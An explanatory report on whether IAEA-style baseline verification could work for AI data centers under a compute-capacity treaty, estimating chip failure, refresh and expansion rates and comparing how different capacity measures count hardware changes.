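# Constant hardware change in data centers and the limits of fixed verification baselines

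## What is a verification baseline, and why does it work for a nuclear reactor?

Verification means checking that the parties to an agreement keep it. Where an agreement covers equipment or material at known sites, inspectors can start by recording what each site contains and how its parts are arranged. Once they have confirmed that record, it serves as a baseline, a verified description of the site on a given date. Under this baseline-and-difference approach, inspectors return later to compare the site with the baseline and ask the operator to explain each difference.

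The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether states divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has used the approach for decades. Some researchers now want to adapt its methods to artificial intelligence. Under their proposals, inspectors would visit data centers, the large buildings full of processors where companies train and run AI models, and might check that total computing capacity stays under an agreed limit. As of December 2026, no agreement that caps data-center computing capacity is in force, so nobody has tried the approach on a data center under a real treaty. The nuclear experience is therefore the natural place to start.

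### From declaration to baseline

The approach has five steps. The operator or its government declares what is at the site. Inspectors visit to check the declaration, and what they confirm becomes the baseline. They return later and list any differences from the baseline. The operator explains each one, and any difference without a good explanation leads to further investigation.

The IAEA's first step follows from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires states that join without nuclear weapons to sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement. "Safeguards" is the agency's word for its accounting and inspection measures. The IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) sets out the rules. A state has 30 days from the end of the month in which its agreement takes effect to report all nuclear material under safeguards. It must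 also describe every existing facility in a design information questionnaire. The model rules allow 60 days for this, although another part of the guidance gives 90 days as typical.

The questionnaire covers the facility's purpose, location and nominal capacity. It also covers the general layout, including the important equipment and the route nuclear material takes through the plant, and the operator's procedures for tracking that material.

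IAEA staff first study the answers at their desks, a step the *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) calls design information examination. They check whether the state has supplied everything the agency needs to plan its inspections. They also draw up an essential equipment list, which names the systems and structures that the facility cannot operate without.

Inspectors then carry out design information verification, checking on site that the operator has built the facility, and runs it, as declared. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Nuclear Reactors* (2014) describes what this can involve. Inspectors may photograph the forms before builders pour the concrete, because nobody can see inside the wall afterwards. Later they walk through the plant with detailed building plans to confirm that the finished structure matches and to look for features the drawings leave out. They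 also work out the plant's maximum capacity, which limits how far anyone could misuse it. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, lists the inspectors' tools, which are mostly simple and include their eyes, basic devices for measuring length, and satellite images. Inspectors sometimes add equipment that can detect alterations to a room or the presence of other underground rooms nearby.

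The resulting baseline describes how the facility is built and what it holds. These two parts go out of date at very different speeds, and the IAEA has separate rules for each.

### Keeping the design record current

The IAEA has the right to verify a facility's design from before construction until the end of decommissioning, so inspectors can repeat their checks at any stage. Between visits, the agency relies on the state to report changes. Its model rules set the following deadlines.

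| What the state reports | When |
|---|---|
| Preliminary design of a new facility | As soon as anyone decides to build it or authorizes construction, whichever comes first |
| Full questionnaire based on construction plans | At least 180 days before construction starts |
| Full questionnaire for the facility as built | At least 180 days before the first nuclear material arrives |
| A proposed significant change | As soon as the operator decides to make it |
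| The significant change as built | As soon as possible after completion |
| Any other change to the design data | With the first inventory change report after completion |

The last three rows matter most here. The reporting period for a significant change starts with the decision to make it, before any work begins. The IAEA explains that a change to the building or to how the operator works may force inspectors to move a camera or install new equipment, which takes time. Minor changes can wait for the next routine report. For each facility, the state and the agency negotiate a document called the facility attachment, which specifies the substantial changes that require advance notice.

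This arrangement assumes that somebody decides on a modification well before it happens. That is a safe assumption at a nuclear plant, where rebuilding a fuel-handling area requires drawings, contractors and a budget, and the decision leaves written records. The rule would be far harder to follow at a site where technicians alter the declared equipment several times a day.

### Keeping the inventory record current

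The IAEA tracks the nuclear material in a facility using something close to bookkeeping. It divides the facility into material balance areas. For each area, the operator must be able to determine the quantity of nuclear material in every transfer in or out and, when necessary, the quantity inside.

Every increase or decrease within the area is an inventory change. The state reports these in inventory change reports, using a two-letter code for the cause. RD stands for a receipt from another area in the same country, SD for a shipment to one, and LN for material that nuclear reactions have turned into something else. Adding the changes to the last physical inventory, with increases as plus and decreases as minus, gives the book inventory, the amount that ought to be there. Inspectors then compare it with what is there. The IAEA writes the calculation as

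MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

where PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X the sum of increases, Y the sum of decreases, and PE the physical inventory at the end. MUF stands for "material unaccounted for".

The agency keeps these accounts by weight, but a simple count shows the logic. Suppose a reactor site starts the year with 400 fuel assemblies, receives 60 new ones and ships out 40 old ones. The book inventory is 420. If inspectors find 420, none of the 100 movements needs further attention. If they find 419, one assembly is missing or one entry is wrong, and somebody has to find out which. The reporting system exists to make this unexplained difference small enough to investigate.

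How small it should be depends on the facility. If all the material stays in intact, countable items, the IAEA expects a result of exactly zero and treats anything else as a sign of a problem, such as an accounting mistake. Plants that process loose powder or liquid never get a result of exactly zero, because every measurement has some error, and they need more elaborate methods.

When inspectors follow up at a reactor, they usually check for incomplete or incorrect records before they suspect anything worse. If that fails, the IAEA can ask the state for an explanation, which helps even when the state lies. Baker argues that compulsory reporting forces a cheating state to tell detailed lies, which are easier to disprove, and gives an example from the agency's inquiry into a suspected secret reactor in Syria. The government had bought large quantities of barite, a mineral, and told the agency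 that it was for shielding radiation-therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration. The agency's basic agreements also allow special inspections, but it seldom carries them out because states widely regard them as appropriate only when credible evidence of a violation already exists.

### Why a power reactor suits the approach

The IAEA's standard case is the light water reactor, which is cooled by ordinary water. Its fuel comes in assemblies, which are bundles of long metal rods filled with uranium. The plant does not normally open these assemblies, and each can carry its own identifier. Fuel follows one path through the plant, from a store for fresh fuel to the reactor core and then to a pool for spent fuel. In the agency's model layout for such a plant, inspectors need to check the fuel stock only at these three places and fuel movements only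 at four points.

The building also helps, because a reactor sits inside a heavy containment structure with few openings. Inspectors can put seals on the openings and cameras above the pools to show whether anyone has touched the fuel between visits. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge. If it is maintained, inspectors can rely on their earlier verified count instead of repeating it.

A baseline also works for a reactor because the most important part of the inventory, the fuel in the core, changes on dates known in advance. Most of the time, it cannot change without someone breaking a seal. Inspectors verify the full physical inventory about once a year, generally while the reactor is shut down. Operators increasingly run reactors for longer stretches, for example 18 months, so in some years the core never opens. In those years, IAEA procedure is for inspectors to check the fuel outside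 the core and accept the list from the last loading for the fuel inside, because the core has been under seal since they last verified it. They check the core the next time it opens.

While the reactor runs, uranium splits, plutonium builds up, and the composition of every assembly changes in ways that are hard to calculate and harder to measure. The baseline still holds because inspectors chose to count assemblies, and an assembly remains one assembly however its contents change. Much of the method's success at reactors comes from that choice of unit. If a plant has equipment for taking an assembly apart to replace a single rod, the IAEA no longer considers the item count intact.

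Inspectors who only counted assemblies would also be easy to fool. An operator could replace a real assembly with a dummy, or borrow assemblies from another site for the inspection. Inspectors therefore read identifiers, measure radiation to confirm that an assembly contains what it should, and sometimes inspect several sites at once.

Safeguards have a good record at declared facilities. Baker searched a wide range of sources and found no case in which a state tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards. "Significant quantity" is the IAEA's term for roughly the amount needed for a first bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. Baker notes that Iraq and Yugoslavia both planned such diversions but did not carry them out. It is hard to know how much credit the inspections deserve, since a state that wanted a bomb could instead use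 facilities it had never declared. A baseline does not cover those facilities, and the same system repeatedly failed to detect them.

### What an AI data center contains

The most important component for an agreement on computing capacity would be the AI chip, a processor designed mainly to train or run AI models. NVIDIA's data-center graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are the best-known kinds. Several AI chips usually sit together in a server, a computer in a metal case that also holds ordinary processors, memory and network cards. Technicians mount servers in racks, tall cabinets that stand in rows. Cables and switches join the chips within a server, the servers within a rack, and the racks to one another. These links, called the interconnect, let thousands of chips work together on one job.

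Power and cooling equipment surrounds the racks. Transformers and distribution gear bring in electricity, and batteries or generators cover interruptions. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, and fans, chilled water or liquid piped close to the chips must carry it away. Operators also keep spare chips or whole servers that take over when others fail.

Chips differ greatly in speed, so a plain count of them is a poor measure of capacity. Analysts often convert to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, which is the computing capacity of one NVIDIA H100, a widely used data-center GPU. A chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two, so a site with 10,000 H100s and 5,000 of these faster chips has 20,000 H100-equivalents. An agreement that used the unit would have to specify how to measure speed, because the ratio between two chips can vary with the type of calculation. *Verifying International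 Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that NVIDIA would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024, after half a million the year before.

### Design verification without a reactor

Baker and colleagues propose applying design information verification to data centers, mainly to make sure that nobody builds one with hidden rooms where undeclared AI chips could run. The checks would include visits during construction, as they do at a nuclear plant.

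They class design verification as one of 15 merely supplementary mechanisms, because each seems either very limited in scope or clearly possible to evade. They still see some value in these mechanisms, since trying to evade one may expose a cheater to another. For example, a company that wants a secret room needs builders, who could tell others about it.

Baker had worked out the idea in more detail two years earlier for a hypothetical agreement, while warning that it was not a policy recommendation. Under that scheme, the operator declares what every room is for. Inspectors count the chips in the server rooms and read the identifiers on some of them. Cameras monitor the rooms that supposedly hold no chips, and satellites look for undeclared construction. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds two measures for the time between visits. Entrances are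 jointly monitored, and cameras pointed at the chips show whether anyone adds, removes or modifies them.

Most of this relies on the building, which makes sense because walls, floors and the main electrical and cooling plant change through construction projects, which take time, involve outside firms and are often visible from above. The IAEA's rule of reporting a change when it is decided could apply to them almost unchanged. A verified plan of a data center might stay accurate for years.

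It would not show how much computing capacity the building contains, though, because an operator could leave every wall in place and fill the same declared room with faster chips. To check a limit on capacity, inspectors also need the equipment list. Changes to that list are harder to plan for than changes to a reactor core, because core fuel moves at planned shutdowns, perhaps 18 months apart, while servers are removed whenever they break.

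## How much hardware in an AI data center changes, and how often?

Operators of a working data center routinely remove or replace broken servers, swap working chips for newer ones (a refresh), add racks and rearrange the network. These four kinds of change, together called churn, happen at very different rates, and some are much better documented than others. Researchers have published counts of failed chips. For refresh, the main public evidence is accounting estimates, which show how long companies expect servers to last but not when they remove them.

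We can compare the streams by imagining a declared site that has 100,000 AI chips and is inspected every 90 days. Clusters of this size exist. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) describes tests at Meta on about 98,000 GPUs spread over several buildings.

### Failed chips

The most useful study of chip replacement is *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025). It analyzed logs from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois that researchers across the United States use for science and AI. The logs cover 448 NVIDIA A100 GPUs for 895 days from October 2022, and 608 newer H100s for 146 days from October 2024. This adds up to 11.7 million hours of GPU operation, or about 1,336 chip-years.

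The logs recorded 16,642 serious errors in that time, and Delta's staff replaced six chips. Four A100s would not start, and two H100s could no longer repair their own memory faults.

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) use this study to calculate a physical replacement rate of about 0.45% a year across the 1,056 GPUs (six replacements over 1,336 chip-years). They use the figure in discussing a proposal to require chip owners to send in randomly chosen chips for checking, and note that at that rate a fleet of 2,000 chips already has about nine swaps a year.

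Because this rate is based on a count of only six, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.16% to 1% a year. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) splits the figure by model and gets 0.36% for the A100 and 0.82% for the H100, but the H100 rate depends on just two chips.

Delta's hardware also seems to be under less strain than a large AI company's would be. Its A100s were busy 51% of the time on average and its H100s 41%. Liquid cooling kept them at around 40°C, and about three-quarters of jobs used a single GPU. The count also leaves out an initial testing period, when errors were almost ten times as frequent and staff replaced faulty hardware. A company that keeps installing new chips would go through that early stage repeatedly.

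Heavy use may matter less than expected, though. Zeoli cites Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which ran 27,756 older V100 GPUs at over 80% utilization for five and a half years. Only 0.4% of them ever had a double-bit error, a serious memory fault. This figure counts one type of fault, not replacements, but it gives little reason to think that busy chips wear out in a few years.

### Why an interrupted job is not a replaced chip

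Figures from larger fleets look far worse. While training its Llama 3 language model on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days. According to Zeoli, faulty GPUs caused 148 of them and the GPUs' memory caused 72. At that rate, GPU and memory faults would interrupt jobs about nine times a year for every 100 chips. This figure counts interrupted jobs, though people often repeat it as a 9% failure rate.

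The difference comes from how training works. In most large jobs, every chip has to finish each step before any can start the next, so one fault stops the whole job. Software then restarts the job from the last saved copy of the model, often with a standby chip in place of the suspect one. Meanwhile, staff take the suspect server out of service, reset it and test it. On Delta, servers with A100s were back in service after an average of 0.88 hours, and servers with H100s after 2.2 hours. Staff replace a chip only when a reset fails and further tests confirm the fault. Many memory faults don't require a replacement, because these GPUs have spare rows of memory and can switch to one at the next reset.

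A single bad machine can also cause many errors. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions, all involving corrupted numbers, to seven servers. In an earlier version of the Delta study, *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) counted 38,905 memory errors of one type, 99% of which came from a single GPU.

The share of interruptions that end with new hardware is less certain. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from training failures, cites results in which restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7% of failures in 19 large jobs at ByteDance and 73% in a study of 256 GPUs. Some of the remaining failures also led to no replacement, since a reset is often enough.

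The causes also vary. Salpekar and colleagues list 678 interruptions of a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. Faults in the GPU or its memory caused 214 of these, a little under a third. Many of the others came from storage drives, cables, other devices inside the server, software bugs and maintenance. Some of those faults would require a technician to work at the rack, but not to replace an AI chip.

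At 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a much smaller cluster, cites an estimate of one every 30 minutes. The faster rate adds up to 7,200 failures over 90 days. An inspector who assumed that each failure meant a replaced chip would expect 7,200 replacements, while Delta's rate implies 111 for the same site.

*ReviveMoE* (2026) cites an IBM report that hardware fails at a rate of 2% to 5% a month and that many failures need repair by the vendor. This rate covers hardware failures in general, so it is not a replacement rate for AI chips. However, vendor repairs may well involve removing equipment from the building, which an inspector would notice. Delta's rate could therefore be much too low for some commercial sites.

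### Spares

Because a reset can take hours, operators need spares to keep large jobs running. Cui and colleagues simulated a month-long job that needed all 608 of Delta's H100s at once. If each recovery took 2.2 hours, the site would need 5% more GPUs (31) to keep the job available 99.9% of the time. Cutting recovery to five minutes reduced that to 2%.

The first version of the study, which covered 1,168 GPUs including a less powerful model, had put the extra capacity at 5% to 20%. The final version gives only the 5% figure, which is the better one to use, although nobody has shown that a result for 608 chips scales up neatly to 100,000. If it did, the site would hold 5,000 spares. At Delta's rate only about 450 chips would break in a whole year, so most of the spares would be covering for chips that were temporarily out of service. (Whether spares count toward a limit on capacity is a separate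 matter.)

An operator's recovery log would be a poor guide to how much hardware changes, or how often. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a training platform with roughly 1,700 to 2,100 AI chips. Between March and July 2025, the share of hardware failures it resolved without human help rose from 43% to 98%. Automatic recovery can restart a job or move it to other machines in the building, but the equipment list stays the same until a technician removes the faulty part.

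### Planned refresh

Most chips leave a data center while they still work. Companies do not publish removal schedules, but they must tell investors the useful life of their servers, which is the number of years over which they spread the purchase cost.

For several years these estimates grew longer. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had moved to six years by 2023, and TechRadar reports that Amazon then went from five years to six. From January 2025, Amazon cut its estimate for some servers and networking equipment back to five years. In its *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2025, it attributes the change to faster technological development, particularly in AI.

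Meta, by contrast, extended the useful life of most of its servers to 5.5 years in the same month, according to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*. CTech reports that Meta has since assigned some non-AI servers a useful life of seven years. If a company replaced its servers at the end of a five- or six-year life, and their ages were evenly spread, it would replace between a sixth and a fifth of them each year.

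Some investors think these lifetimes are much too long for AI chips. Michael Burry, who bet against the US housing market before the 2008 crash, puts them closer to two or three years. According to the National Law Review, Nvidia replies that its customers use four to six years because that is how long the chips prove useful. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) cites Burry's estimate that the biggest companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028.

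Much of the disagreement is about what a chip's "life" means. Brightman, a critic whose argument is reported in Fortune (2026), considers an AI chip economically dead once its revenue no longer covers its running costs, the cost of capital and a yearly share of its purchase price. Falling rental prices can bring that point forward quickly. Zeoli reports that an H100 rented for more than $8 an hour in mid-2023 and for $2.75 in September 2026.

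An owner deciding whether to unplug a chip compares what it earns with what it costs to run, because the purchase money is already spent. An A100 now rents for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour, by Zeoli's figures, and costs about $0.40 an hour to run. A chip can therefore be worth running after six years even if it was a disappointing investment after three. Rajgopal argues, from the investor's side, that the accounting isn't proven right just because old chips still work. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, is not persuaded that the companies' estimates are unreasonable.

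An inspector needs to know when operators unplug chips, and the evidence on this favors longer lives. Google Cloud shut down its last P100 GPUs in September 2026, which Zeoli counts as nine years after the chip's launch. Microsoft's Azure retired the V100 at eight years. These ages overstate the life of a typical chip because they run from the model's launch to the removal of the last units. A P100 that Google installed two years after launch would have served seven years at most. A site short of electricity might also remove old chips much sooner, because newer ones do more computing with the same power.

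A five-year service life is therefore a reasonable middle value for the 100,000-chip site, with three and eight years as the low and high cases. At five years, the operator would remove 20,000 chips each year, or about 4,930 in 90 days.

The chips would be unlikely to leave at an even pace, however. According to *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an installed rack is rarely dismantled or moved, so a refresh probably proceeds by whole racks or rooms. If an operator filled a site within one year, the site might see almost no refresh for four years and then have all 100,000 chips replaced in the fifth, or nearly 25,000 in each 90-day period of that year.

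### Expansion

Spending on new data centers has grown so quickly that the industry now adds far more hardware than it retires. Zeoli puts capital spending by the four largest buyers at roughly $230 billion in 2024, $380 billion in 2025 and a planned $670 billion in 2026. Amazon expected to invest about $200 billion in 2026, though not all of it in computing. In 2025 Amazon reported adding 3.8 gigawatts of power capacity in 12 months.

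These totals cover whole companies, and much of the growth happens at new sites. A single building may fill up in a few steps and then stop growing. If a 100,000-chip site grew by 50% a year, a rate Zeoli uses to model the industry's fleet, it would gain about 10,500 chips in 90 days, but none once it ran out of space or power.

Growth also keeps a fleet young, so fewer chips are due for refresh. In Zeoli's model, 61% of the chips in a fleet growing by 50% a year are in their first two years, against 33% in a fleet that is not growing. If chips last five years, the same arithmetic implies that 7.6% of the growing fleet would reach the end of their life in a given year, compared with 20% without growth. A site with that mix of ages would refresh about 1,870 chips in 90 days rather than 4,930. Refresh may therefore look less important during the current boom than it will be when the chips of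 2025 and 2026 grow old.

### Network failures and rewiring

A large interconnect contains many cables, network cards, switches and optical modules, which turn electrical signals into light. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (Borrill, 2026) cites production data from the Chinese company Alibaba, where 0.057% of the links between servers and their nearest switches failed each month, along with 0.051% of those switches. At these rates, if each of the site's 100,000 chips has one such link, 57 links would fail each month, or about 170 in 90 days. For every 1,000 switches, about one would fail every two months.

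At the link failure rate Alibaba recorded in its working clusters, a 100,000-GPU cluster would go about 13 hours between failures. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between GPUs, cites a calculation that puts the first job failure within half an hour. That calculation assumes links last five years on average, so 20% fail each year, about thirty times Alibaba's rate. The Alibaba figure deserves more weight because it comes from clusters in use.

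Many network faults also clear up by themselves. A link can flap, meaning it drops out briefly and then returns. Borrill reproduces, without endorsing, an industry projection that assumes an optical module flaps about once every 300,000 hours and fails permanently about once every 10 million hours. On those assumptions, there would be about 33 flaps for every module a technician had to replace.

Expansion changes the network's layout, unlike replacing a broken cable. In the Meta network that Salpekar and colleagues describe, the top layer of switches in each building connects directly to the top layer in every other building. Adding a fifth building to a group of four therefore means running a new set of links to each existing building. An inspector would find new cables in those four buildings even though their chips had not changed.

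Optical circuit switches can change the network layout without anyone touching a cable. They steer light from one fiber to another, often with tiny movable mirrors. If fibers from racks A, B and C all run to the same switch, and it currently joins A to B, the operator can send a command that turns the mirrors and joins A to C instead. Google uses such switches with its TPU v4 chips, partly to route around faults.

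An operator could do this kind of rewiring whenever a new job needs a different arrangement, so it has no yearly rate. A photograph of the cables would still be accurate after the change, but it would not show which chips can work closely together. Inspectors would need the switch settings to determine that, and those settings would be valid only until the next command changed them.

### The 100,000-chip site after 90 days

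The table applies these rates to the site. The chip figures assume the operator replaces each failed or retired chip with one other chip. This makes the streams easy to compare but is not always realistic.

| Change | Assumed rate | Number in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Failed chips, Delta's rate | 0.45% a year | 111 |
| Failed chips, ten times Delta's rate | 4.5% a year | 1,110 |
| Refresh, three-year life | 33% a year | 8,220 |
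| Refresh, five-year life | 20% a year | 4,930 |
| Refresh, eight-year life | 12.5% a year | 3,080 |
| Expansion, while the site is growing | 50% a year | 10,500 |
| Failed server links, one per chip | 0.057% a month | 170 |

At a site that has stopped growing, planned refresh replaces about 44 chips for every one that fails, assuming a five-year life. The failure rate is the least certain number in this comparison, but it would have to reach 20% a year for failures to equal refresh. At ten times Delta's rate, failures would account for 18% of all chip replacements instead of 2%, and refresh would still replace more than four times as many chips. Even the misread 9% figure from Llama 3 would give only about 2,200 replacements.

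IBM's figures could pass that point. If every hardware failure IBM reported required a new AI chip, the site would replace about 6,000 to 15,000 chips in 90 days. Nothing in the report suggests that they all did, but the possibility is a reason to measure replacement rates at commercial sites before relying on Delta's.

Repair practice could matter just as much. Some of Delta's servers hold eight GPUs. If technicians at the 100,000-chip site replaced a whole eight-chip server whenever one chip failed, 111 failures would change 888 serial numbers on the inspectors' list. At ten times the failure rate, the number would be 8,880, well above the 4,930 from refresh. Many of the removed chips would still work and might return later in a repaired server, perhaps in a different rack.

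An operator could tell inspectors about a refresh in advance, much as a nuclear plant reports a planned modification, because it has to order 4,930 new chips and schedule their installation. Failures would happen without warning, at a little over one chip a day at Delta's rate and about twelve a day at ten times that rate.

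## Which changes add capacity that an agreement would limit?

An inspector who returns to the 100,000-chip site after 90 days may find thousands of new serial numbers. These changes are treaty-relevant growth only if they increase the quantity that the agreement limits. The same delivery of chips can be a large increase by one measure and no increase by another, so negotiators have to choose the measure before inspectors can tell permitted changes from forbidden ones.

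An agreement could limit the number of AI chips or their total computing capacity in H100-equivalents. It could also limit the total fast memory packaged with the chips, or the number of chips that can work together on one job.

### What existing proposals limit

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements or for ways of verifying them. Four set numerical limits, and all four limit the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A FLOP is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Two of the four also prohibit processing speeds above a set limit, which is 10¹⁹ FLOP per second in *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and 10²⁰ in a proposal by Aguirre.

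An H100 can do 989 trillion FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, so these limits correspond to roughly 10,000 and 101,000 H100s. If Aguirre's limit applied to a whole site, a site with 100,000 H100s would be about 1% below it. Replacing 750 of them with chips 2.5 times as fast would put the site over the limit.

A 2023 US executive order used the same speed, 10²⁰ operations per second, in a reporting rule for cloud companies. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the rule applied only to clusters whose networks also exceeded 100 gigabits per second. The government revoked the order in January 2025.

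*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed definition of the capacity an agreement would limit. Its draft treaty would halt work toward AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and would require every "covered chip cluster" to be in a declared and monitored facility.

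A set of AI chips is a covered chip cluster if its computing capacity exceeds 16 H100-equivalents or its memory exceeds 1,280 gigabytes (GB), the memory of 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same set if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if someone has networked them to run jobs together. Three servers with eight H100s each in one building are therefore a covered cluster, but two are not, because their 16 chips only equal the limits.

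Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s partly because so few chips train slowly. They estimate that 16 would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, where the draft starts requiring approval for a training run, and two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where it prohibits the run. Few private individuals own 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The bandwidth figure is higher than internet connections outside data centers usually provide. The memory test is meant to stop people from splitting a forbidden training run among many small groups of chips.

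This draft limits training runs but not the total capacity of a declared site. On the same assumptions about speed, 100,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours. A site of that size could break the rule without growing, so inspectors would have to monitor what the chips compute. The equipment list would mainly help them confirm that no chips had left. The rest of this section considers agreements that cap capacity itself, for which the list matters more.

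### Six changes and four measures

The table shows how each kind of change affects a site that starts with 100,000 H100s in use. The added rack contains 72 of NVIDIA's current Rubin GPUs, with capacity counted at 16 bits. The 5,000 spares equal 5% of the H100s in use, the proportion that Cui and colleagues calculated for Delta.

| Change | Number of chips | H100-equivalents | Memory | Chips that can work on one job |
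|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed H100s replaced by other H100s | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| 20,000 H100s replaced by chips 2.5 times as fast | No change | +30,000 | Up, if each new chip has more | No change |
| One rack of Rubin GPUs added | +72 | +291 | +20.7 terabytes | +72, if connected |
| 5,000 spare H100s switched on | +5,000 | +5,000 | +400 terabytes | Up to +5,000 |
| Four separate groups of 25,000 joined | No change | No change | No change | From 25,000 to 100,000 |
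| 20,000 old H100s kept running beside successors 2.5 times as fast | +20,000 | +50,000 | Up by all the new chips' memory | Up to +20,000 |

Like-for-like replacement, in which the new part has the same model and performance as the old one, is the only change that affects none of the columns. Even then, chips with the same model name may perform differently. NVIDIA lists the H100's maximum power as configurable, up to 700 watts, and a chip with a lower power limit may run more slowly. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* describes a late increase in the Rubin GPU's power rating from 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts to make it faster. Inspectors could avoid arguments about settings by counting each model at its highest rated speed.

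The entries for spares depend on whether the agreement counts only chips in use or every chip on site. In the first case, the operator can add 5,000 H100-equivalents by switching on its spares. In the second, the spares are already in the total, so switching them on adds nothing. Counting every chip is safer for the other parties, but it reduces usable capacity. With a cap of 100,000 and spares equal to 5% of the chips in use, the operator could run only about 95,200 chips at a time.

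Scher and colleagues' draft counts broken, surplus and decommissioned chips as working ones until officials certify their destruction, so an operator can't get a working chip off the list by calling it broken. Each routine repair also temporarily adds a chip to the count, because the failed chip and its replacement are both counted. At Delta's failure rate, the excess would be at most about 111 chips after 90 days, so a small tolerance could cover it.

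Old chips that stay in use are a bigger problem. If a site receives 20,000 faster chips and moves its old H100s to another room, where they keep running, it gains 50,000 H100-equivalents rather than the 30,000 it would gain by retiring them. The delivery still looks like an ordinary refresh, and the operator may well call it one. Operators have a reason to keep old chips running, since they can still be profitable. *AI Chip Sales* is a database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. It doesn't estimate how many chips have been retired, but it says many sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service.

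Sending the old chips to another data center in the same country reduces capacity only at the site they leave. If the agreement caps the country's total, those chips still count in full.

### When an ordinary refresh is itself growth

The hardest case is a refresh that the operator carries out exactly as it says. If a site has 100,000 H100s with a five-year service life, the operator replaces 20,000 of them each year. When the new chips are 2.5 times as fast, one year's replacement raises the site's capacity from 100,000 to 130,000 H100-equivalents, even though the number of chips stays the same. The remaining H100s provide 80,000 of that total and the new chips provide 50,000.

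The operator has added as much computing capacity as a new data center with 30,000 H100s would, without increasing its number of chips. If it adds the same amount every year, the site will reach 250,000 H100-equivalents after five years. The operator has hidden nothing from inspectors, and a well-run data center would make the same swaps anyway.

A factor of 2.5 is realistic. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with a combined capacity of 2 million H100-equivalents, or an average of 2.5 each. The number of chips rose by about 65% from the previous quarter, while their total capacity doubled.

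The newest chips are further ahead, but how far depends on the number format. AI chips calculate faster with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit numbers, which are more precise. NVIDIA rates its Rubin GPU at 4,000 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, or 4.0 H100-equivalents. With 8-bit numbers, the rating is 17,500 trillion, compared with 1,979 trillion for the H100, or 8.8 H100-equivalents.

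(NVIDIA's own page for the H100 gives speeds twice as high as these. They rely on sparsity, a technique that skips some of the zeros in a calculation. The Rubin figures here do not, so anyone who compared the two sets directly would get half the right answer.)

In the draft treaty, Scher and colleagues define an H100-equivalent as either 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second or a "total processing performance" of 15,824, which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits per operation. The two measures are equal for an H100, since 989 × 16 = 15,824, but a Rubin GPU counts as 4.0 H100-equivalents by the first and 8.8 by the second. Four Rubin GPUs would be a covered chip cluster by the first measure, but two would be enough by the second.

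Epoch AI counts 8-bit operations and argues that the choice seldom matters, because halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's speed. Rubin is an exception, because halving the bits more than quadruples its speed. The chip industry analyst SemiAnalysis found that Rubin is about 3.5 times as fast as NVIDIA's previous generation, the GB200, at 8 bits but only about 1.6 times as fast at 16. If chip designers keep concentrating on shorter formats, a limit that counts 16-bit operations will miss more of the growth with every generation.

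Electricity also affects how many new chips an operator can install. According to NVIDIA's *Planning a Data Center Deployment*, a server with eight H100s draws at most 10.2 kilowatts, so the 20,000 old chips would need up to 25.5 megawatts, not counting cooling. NVIDIA lists a design power of 227 kilowatts for a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, so the same supply could run 112 racks, or 8,064 chips. The table compares this with a one-for-one replacement.

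| | Chips at the site | H100-equivalents at 16 bits | H100-equivalents at 8 bits | Memory (petabytes) | Power for the replaced part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the refresh | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 8.0 | 25.5 MW |
| 20,000 Rubin GPUs (equal numbers) | 100,000 | 160,900 | 256,900 | 12.2 | 63.1 MW |
| 8,064 Rubin GPUs (equal power) | 88,064 | 112,600 | 151,300 | 8.7 | 25.4 MW |

Replacing the chips one for one adds the most capacity, but it would also be easier to notice. The operator would need nearly 38 megawatts of extra power and matching cooling, which usually means new transformers and other building work. The equal-power refresh needs no new supply and leaves the site with 12% fewer chips. Under a cap on the number of chips, this would count as a reduction, even though computing capacity had risen by 13% or 51%, depending on the format.

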